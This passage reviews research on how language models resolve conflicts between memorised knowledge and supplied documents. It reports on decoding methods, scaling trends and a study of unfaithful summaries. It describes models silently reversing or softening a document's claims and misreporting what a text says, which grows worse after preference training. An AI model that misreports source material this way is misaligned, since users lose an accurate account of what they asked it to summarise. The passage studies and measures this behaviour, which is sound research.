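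Entropy isn't symmetric, so it could help if models were more certain when they were right. Pham and Tran scored CK-PLUG's automatic version by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It scored 11.4 overall, compared with 27.5 for ordinary decoding, and did especially badly on false facts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the prompts also differed. The prompt for ordinary decoding warned that either source could be wrong and allowed the model to decline, while CK-PLUG used its own plain question-and-answer prompt.

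The harder case is the third row of the entropy example, where a false text leaves the model confident. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites evidence that models readily defer to false texts that are coherent and convincing. Some contradictions are easier to reject. In an example from *Task Matters* (2025), a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact. A text could contradict this by attributing the grooves to Mars's gravity or to a dance party, and common sense rules out only the party. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) treats its own test with planted misconceptions as a worst case, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary searches return persuasive errors.

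### Using intent and reliability

The methods that handle false texts better add information that the two distributions don't contain. Jin and colleagues add the user's instruction and a check on whether memory is stable. Their method runs the model with the user's prompt, a prompt to follow the text and three prompts without the text, then combines the probabilities:

P(final) ∝ P(user's prompt) × [P(text) / P(memory)]^λ

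The text is favoured when λ is positive and memory when it is negative. The sign depends on the instruction and on how certain the model is when it answers from each source. When the three answers from memory agree and the model strongly prefers them, the method can skip this step and use the memorised answer.

Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without a text. With a false text, it answered 42.0% correctly, even though the prompt told it to be sceptical. The method raised this to 77.0%. It raised accuracy by an average of 43.9 points across three sets of false texts and lowered it by an average of 4.8 points across three sets of correct texts. If real documents resembled these tests, the method would improve overall accuracy once about 10% of them were false. When the prompt instead told the model to follow the text, the method raised agreement with the false texts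 in the first set from 63.0% to 81.0%.

Pham and Tran ask the user to estimate π, the share of texts that are right. Their system has the model write down what it knows, estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct, and adjusts the candidates that came from the text:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit P is log[P / (1 − P)], and π₀ is the share of correct texts in training, 25%. If the user expected 75% of the texts to be correct, an answer's P would rise from 0.40 to 0.86. The system answers only if the best candidate's probability is above 0.5.

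On GRACE, this method scored 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27.5 for ordinary decoding. It did worse when one source was nearly useless. On a test where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where Qwen3.5-35B's memory was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary decoding.

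## Does the gap grow or shrink with larger and more heavily trained models?

All six published token-level cases come from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023. The accuracy tests of DeCK and PromptCD also covered other models, all from 2023 and 2024 and with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger and more heavily trained models may have memorised facts more firmly, which would leave the supplied answer further behind the memorised one, or they may follow instructions better, which would make them more likely to give the supplied answer.

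### The trend in the first tests

On MQuAKE-3K, in-context editing produced the new answer on 85.4% of questions for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, 63.8% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 31.6% for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. DeCK raised all three scores but did not change their order. Bi and colleagues suggested that models retain more stubborn knowledge as they grow, which would explain the drop from 7B to 13B. LLaMA-3 is barely larger than the 7B model, so they attributed its low score to more refined pretraining and instruction tuning, which may have made it more confident in what it had learned.

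Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Only the two LLaMA-2 models can be compared on size, because LLaMA-3 differs from both in training as well as size. Bi and colleagues also tested a fourth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 34.1%, 51 points below LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Those two models are about the same size, so something other than size must have a large effect.

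The drop from 7B to 13B also depended on the editing method. When the system had to retrieve the relevant facts for the same questions, the two models scored within 1.3 points of each other with both in-context editing and MeLLo. ROME, which changes a model's weights instead of its prompt, scored 18.2% with the 7B model and 39.4% with the 13B model.

ROME also did as well on the 13B model's two stubborn sets (42.5% and 40.2%) as on ordinary questions, whereas in-context editing fell from 63.8% to 38.9% and 29.4%. The facts that were harder to change with a prompt were therefore no harder to change in the weights. Strong memories could still be the cause, because ROME overwrites the stored fact and its success may not depend on how strongly that fact was stored.

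The ranking doesn't hold in the group's later tests either. On counterfactual Natural Questions, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B-chat matched the passage about equally often without a special prompt, and LLaMA-3 matched it 10 points more often than LLaMA-2 with the attributed prompt. LLaMA-3's low score on MQuAKE may be due as much to the multi-step questions or the worked examples as to a stronger memory.

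### Summaries of documents that contradict the model

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, testing 22 model versions from eight families, including several sizes and stages of training. They asked the models to summarise a document in one sentence. They chose summarisation because a summary should report what the document claims, even if the claim is false.

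The dataset contains 940 pairs of documents, which average 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. In the confirming version, the claim agrees with what models learned in training, and in the opposing version it conflicts. One opposing document said the study had concluded that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but GPT-4o's summary reported that the study had found no evidence of harm.

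A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate disclaimer. Softening "confirmed" to "claims" counted as a failure. The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = % of faithful summaries (confirming) − % of faithful summaries (opposing)

This gap is the difference between outputs for two kinds of document, so it isn't the gap between probability and output that defines latent alignment. Under a plain request for a summary, it ranged from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model summarised at least 94.5% of the confirming documents faithfully, so the failures weren't due to an inability to summarise. A language model labelled the outputs. It agreed closely with human annotators on 100 examples, but all 100 came from a single model.

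### Larger models

In all five families with two sizes, the larger model's final version had the wider gap. The difference between sizes was large for Llama-3.1 (7.2 points at 8B and 26.1 at 70B) and small for Gemma-3 (10.7 at 12B and 13.5 at 27B). Zahraei and colleagues call this pattern a "reverse scaling law".

Comparisons between model families show how much training matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3 8B started from the same pretrained model, but their final versions had gaps of 7.2 and 23.2 points. GPT-4o's gap was 20.5 points, smaller than Llama-3.1-70B's.

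The gap also varied with the document's subject. Across the 22 versions, it averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, and 16.8 points on factual and mathematical claims. On matters of opinion, where models have no firmly memorised answer, it was always within five points of zero.

Fifty-two of the documents each assert a false fact, which makes them the closest to the France case. On these, the share of faithful summaries fell from 86.5% for the final OLMo-3 7B to 57.7% for the 32B version, but rose from 78.8% for Gemma-3 12B to 88.5% for 27B. A single document changes the share by about two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The OLMo drop is too large to dismiss, but the Gemma result shows that larger models don't always report false facts less faithfully.

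### The jump at preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns from example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Some models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the FaithGap, in points, after each stage.

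| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference training in all four models, and the last stage did little to reduce it. Before preference training, the larger Tulu-3 model had a slightly narrower gap than the smaller one. Its gap became the wider of the two only with preference training.

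The failures also became harder to notice. On safety topics, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while visible hedging barely increased.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference data penalises repeating a harmful claim more than misreporting a document. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the Tulu-3 data, once in full and once without the safety examples. After preference training, the gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with the safety examples and 32.9 without them. But on factual and mathematical claims, preference training widened the gap from 10.0 to 20.8 points with the safety examples and from 10.3 to 25.0 without them. Safety training therefore can't explain conflicts in which a memorised fact overrides a supplied one.

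The Tulu-3 reward model, which scores responses according to learned preferences, provides a better clue. Zahraei and colleagues gave it pairs of responses, one repeating the document's claim and one departing from it. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion, but in only 23.1% of the 104 pairs about false facts. Training a model towards these scores would teach it to correct a false document. The researchers caution that the test measures the preference data and the reward model, and doesn't establish that DPO itself causes the problem.

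Preference training can also narrow the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated Tulu-3 8B's preference training with faithful summaries of opposing documents as the preferred responses, the gap was 10.7 points instead of 21.6. They didn't measure whether the new version was less safe or less capable.

The increase was less consistent when the models answered a question about each document instead of summarising it. Tulu-3 70B's gap still rose, from 13.0 to 35.1 points, but Tulu-3 8B's fell slightly, from 26.3 to 23.2. The effect of preference training on summaries may not fully extend to the question-answering tests in which Bi and colleagues observed latent alignment.

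### Reasoning before the summary

Asking a model to think step by step before summarising widened the gap in 17 of the 22 versions. The largest increase was in Llama-3.1-70B, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. In the four Tulu-3 versions with preference training, reasoning narrowed the gap by 1.2 to 5.1 points.

Claude Sonnet's gap stayed at about 32 points, but its rate of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for opposing documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% for confirming ones. After reasoning, it often treated even true documents as parody or fiction. The FaithGap is the difference between the two rates, so it barely changes when both fall by similar amounts.

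Reasoning had the opposite effect on real text. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit, and the average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5% when the models reasoned first. Silent reversals almost disappeared with or without reasoning, and hedging became the most common failure. The posts were much shorter and less assertive than the artificial documents, which may have left less for the models to dispute.

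### Asking explicitly for faithfulness

The plain prompt in this study isn't a positive prompt in Bi and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't tell the model to set its own knowledge aside. A second prompt, which Zahraei and colleagues tried on 15 of the versions, comes closer. It tells the model to "report ONLY what the document states" and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. The table shows what share of the summaries of opposing documents were faithful, for the four families in which they tested final versions of two sizes.

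| Family | Sizes | Plain prompt | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8B / 70B | 89.9% / 69.6% | 87.8% / 86.8% |
| Tulu-3 | 8B / 70B | 73.2% / 65.2% | 68.0% / 78.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 7B / 32B | 86.8% / 75.9% | 93.5% / 88.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 12B / 27B | 86.7% / 85.0% | 80.1% / 93.5% |

Under the plain prompt, the larger model was less faithful than the smaller one in every family. With the explicit instruction, it was more faithful in two families and within five points of the smaller model in the others. Much of the apparent harm from size was therefore a difference in default behavior, which an instruction could largely correct.

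In question answering, the gap was larger at 70B than at 8B, even though that prompt also told the models to report only what the document says. Llama-3.1's gap was 19.8 points at 8B and 39.1 at 70B, and Tulu-3's was 21.9 at 8B and 34.9 at 70B.

The explicit instruction left many failures in place. The median improvement across the 15 versions was 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Claude Sonnet improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%, with no improvement on the 52 false facts. Four versions became less faithful. Gemma-3 12B had often repeated a claim about social bias and added a separate disclaimer, which counted as faithful. The instruction banned such comments, and Gemma's score on that category fell by 26.3 points.

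### Removing one direction from Gemma-3

Zahraei and colleagues also looked for the source of the failures inside Gemma-3-27B, as the steering studies did for conflicts between memory and text. For each of 82 document pairs, they subtracted the model's residual stream for the confirming version from its residual stream for the opposing version. At layer 30, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences. Removing that direction raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30. Eleven of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, and one faithful summary became unfaithful.

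The researchers warn that this is a "small, hand-selected, safety-only subset". They present the result as proof that an internal change can affect the behaviour, and don't estimate how often it would work. They also say they chose only cases in which the model's summary of the opposing document was unfaithful, yet 18 of the 30 counted as faithful before the intervention. The final keyword scoring may have disagreed with the labels they used to select the cases. When they used a language model as the judge on a different set of unfaithful cases, the intervention corrected only four of six.

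In a separate test on 100 documents, steering along a related direction at layer 25 raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%. When the researchers projected the direction onto the model's vocabulary at layer 41, "according" appeared at one end and words such as "despite" and "unfortunately" at the other. The direction may therefore control whether the model writes like a report or a rebuttal, rather than whether it relies on memory or the text.

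### Following an instruction against a pattern

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, found no tendency for larger models to be better at following an instruction when something else in the prompt conflicts with it. They told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, for example with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, and recorded how the model answered the next question.

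With fixed answers like these, models followed the instruction at average rates from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Three models with 70 billion parameters averaged 99%, 89% and 2%. When the instruction called for varied responses, such as translations or computer code, the range was narrower, from 4% to 70%. Scores on a science test and a standard instruction-following test were not statistically significant predictors of these rates.

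Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. On the varied tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. Of the training stages, preference training helped a 32B OLMo model most, but in Zahraei and colleagues' tests it made a closely related model worse at reporting what documents say. More training can therefore make a model better at following an instruction but less faithful to a text.

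Camassa and Shiller's test bears only indirectly on latent alignment, because the instruction and the pattern are both in the prompt and training usually favours neither. When training did favour one, the effect was sometimes large. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the fixed-answer instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or praised helpfulness, but 6% of the time when it was false or disparaged helpfulness.

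### What decides which source wins

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* offers a reason why studies of different models disagree. It argues that researchers have compared situations in which different factors decide the outcome:

- **The prompt contains one document and a question:** the coherence of the document matters most.
- **The model has already given its own answer:** how well it knows the fact matters most.
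- **The prompt names the source to use:** that instruction matters most.

The claim about coherence rests on a comparison of earlier studies, and the paper doesn't test it directly. Results from five recent models support the other two claims. When a single false sentence came before a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had answered the question in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

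The instruction test resembles a pair of polarity prompts. It used 100 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. The table shows how often they still gave it when told to use their own knowledge.

| Model | Followed the document anyway |
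|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

These results suggest that the gap doesn't always grow as models improve. For simple false facts, recent models followed the text almost every time even without an instruction, so a positive prompt could change little. The opposite instruction often failed, with Llama and DeepSeek repeating the document after being told to ignore it. Some of those answers probably reflect missing knowledge, since without a document both models correctly answered fewer than half of a larger set of such questions. But even on the best-known third of the subjects, DeepSeek followed the document 39.4% of the time.

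Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document every time here but faithfully summarized only 75.5% of Zahraei and colleagues' opposing documents, even when given their explicit instruction. Those documents often contained claims more offensive or dangerous than the wrong name for a film's director. The scoring also differed, since an answer beginning "According to the document" would pass a test that checks only for the false name, but Zahraei and colleagues would count it as hedging.

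### Probabilities in a newer model

Nearly all of this newer evidence comes from finished text. It shows that prompts fall short, but not whether they raised the faithful answer's probability a lot, as in the French case, or not at all.

Zahraei and colleagues did measure probabilities in one model, OLMo-3 7B. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final version and kept the documents that had produced both faithful and unfaithful ones. They then scored the same summaries with the model from each stage of training:

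score = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / |y|

Here y is the summary, |y| is its length in tokens, and x is the prompt, including the document. The score is how much the prompt raises the summary's log-probability per token.

The faithful summary scored higher in more than half of the comparisons at every stage. On safety topics, this preference weakened during preference training and recovered only partly. On factual and mathematical claims, it weakened very little and ended stronger than in the pretrained model, yet the FaithGap on those claims widened from 9.7 points after SFT to 15.3 in the final version. So the outputs became less faithful while the prompt continued to favour faithful summaries, which is the pattern latent alignment would produce.

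The measurement doesn't show latent alignment, for two reasons. Subtracting log P(y) removes any advantage a summary had before x was added, so the score doesn't show which summary was more probable given x. And x contains both the document and the instruction to summarise it, so the score can't separate their effects. Scoring the same summaries with and without the instruction, while keeping the document in place, would isolate the instruction's effect. For models that reason before they answer, researchers would have to sample complete responses instead, because single-token readings fail.
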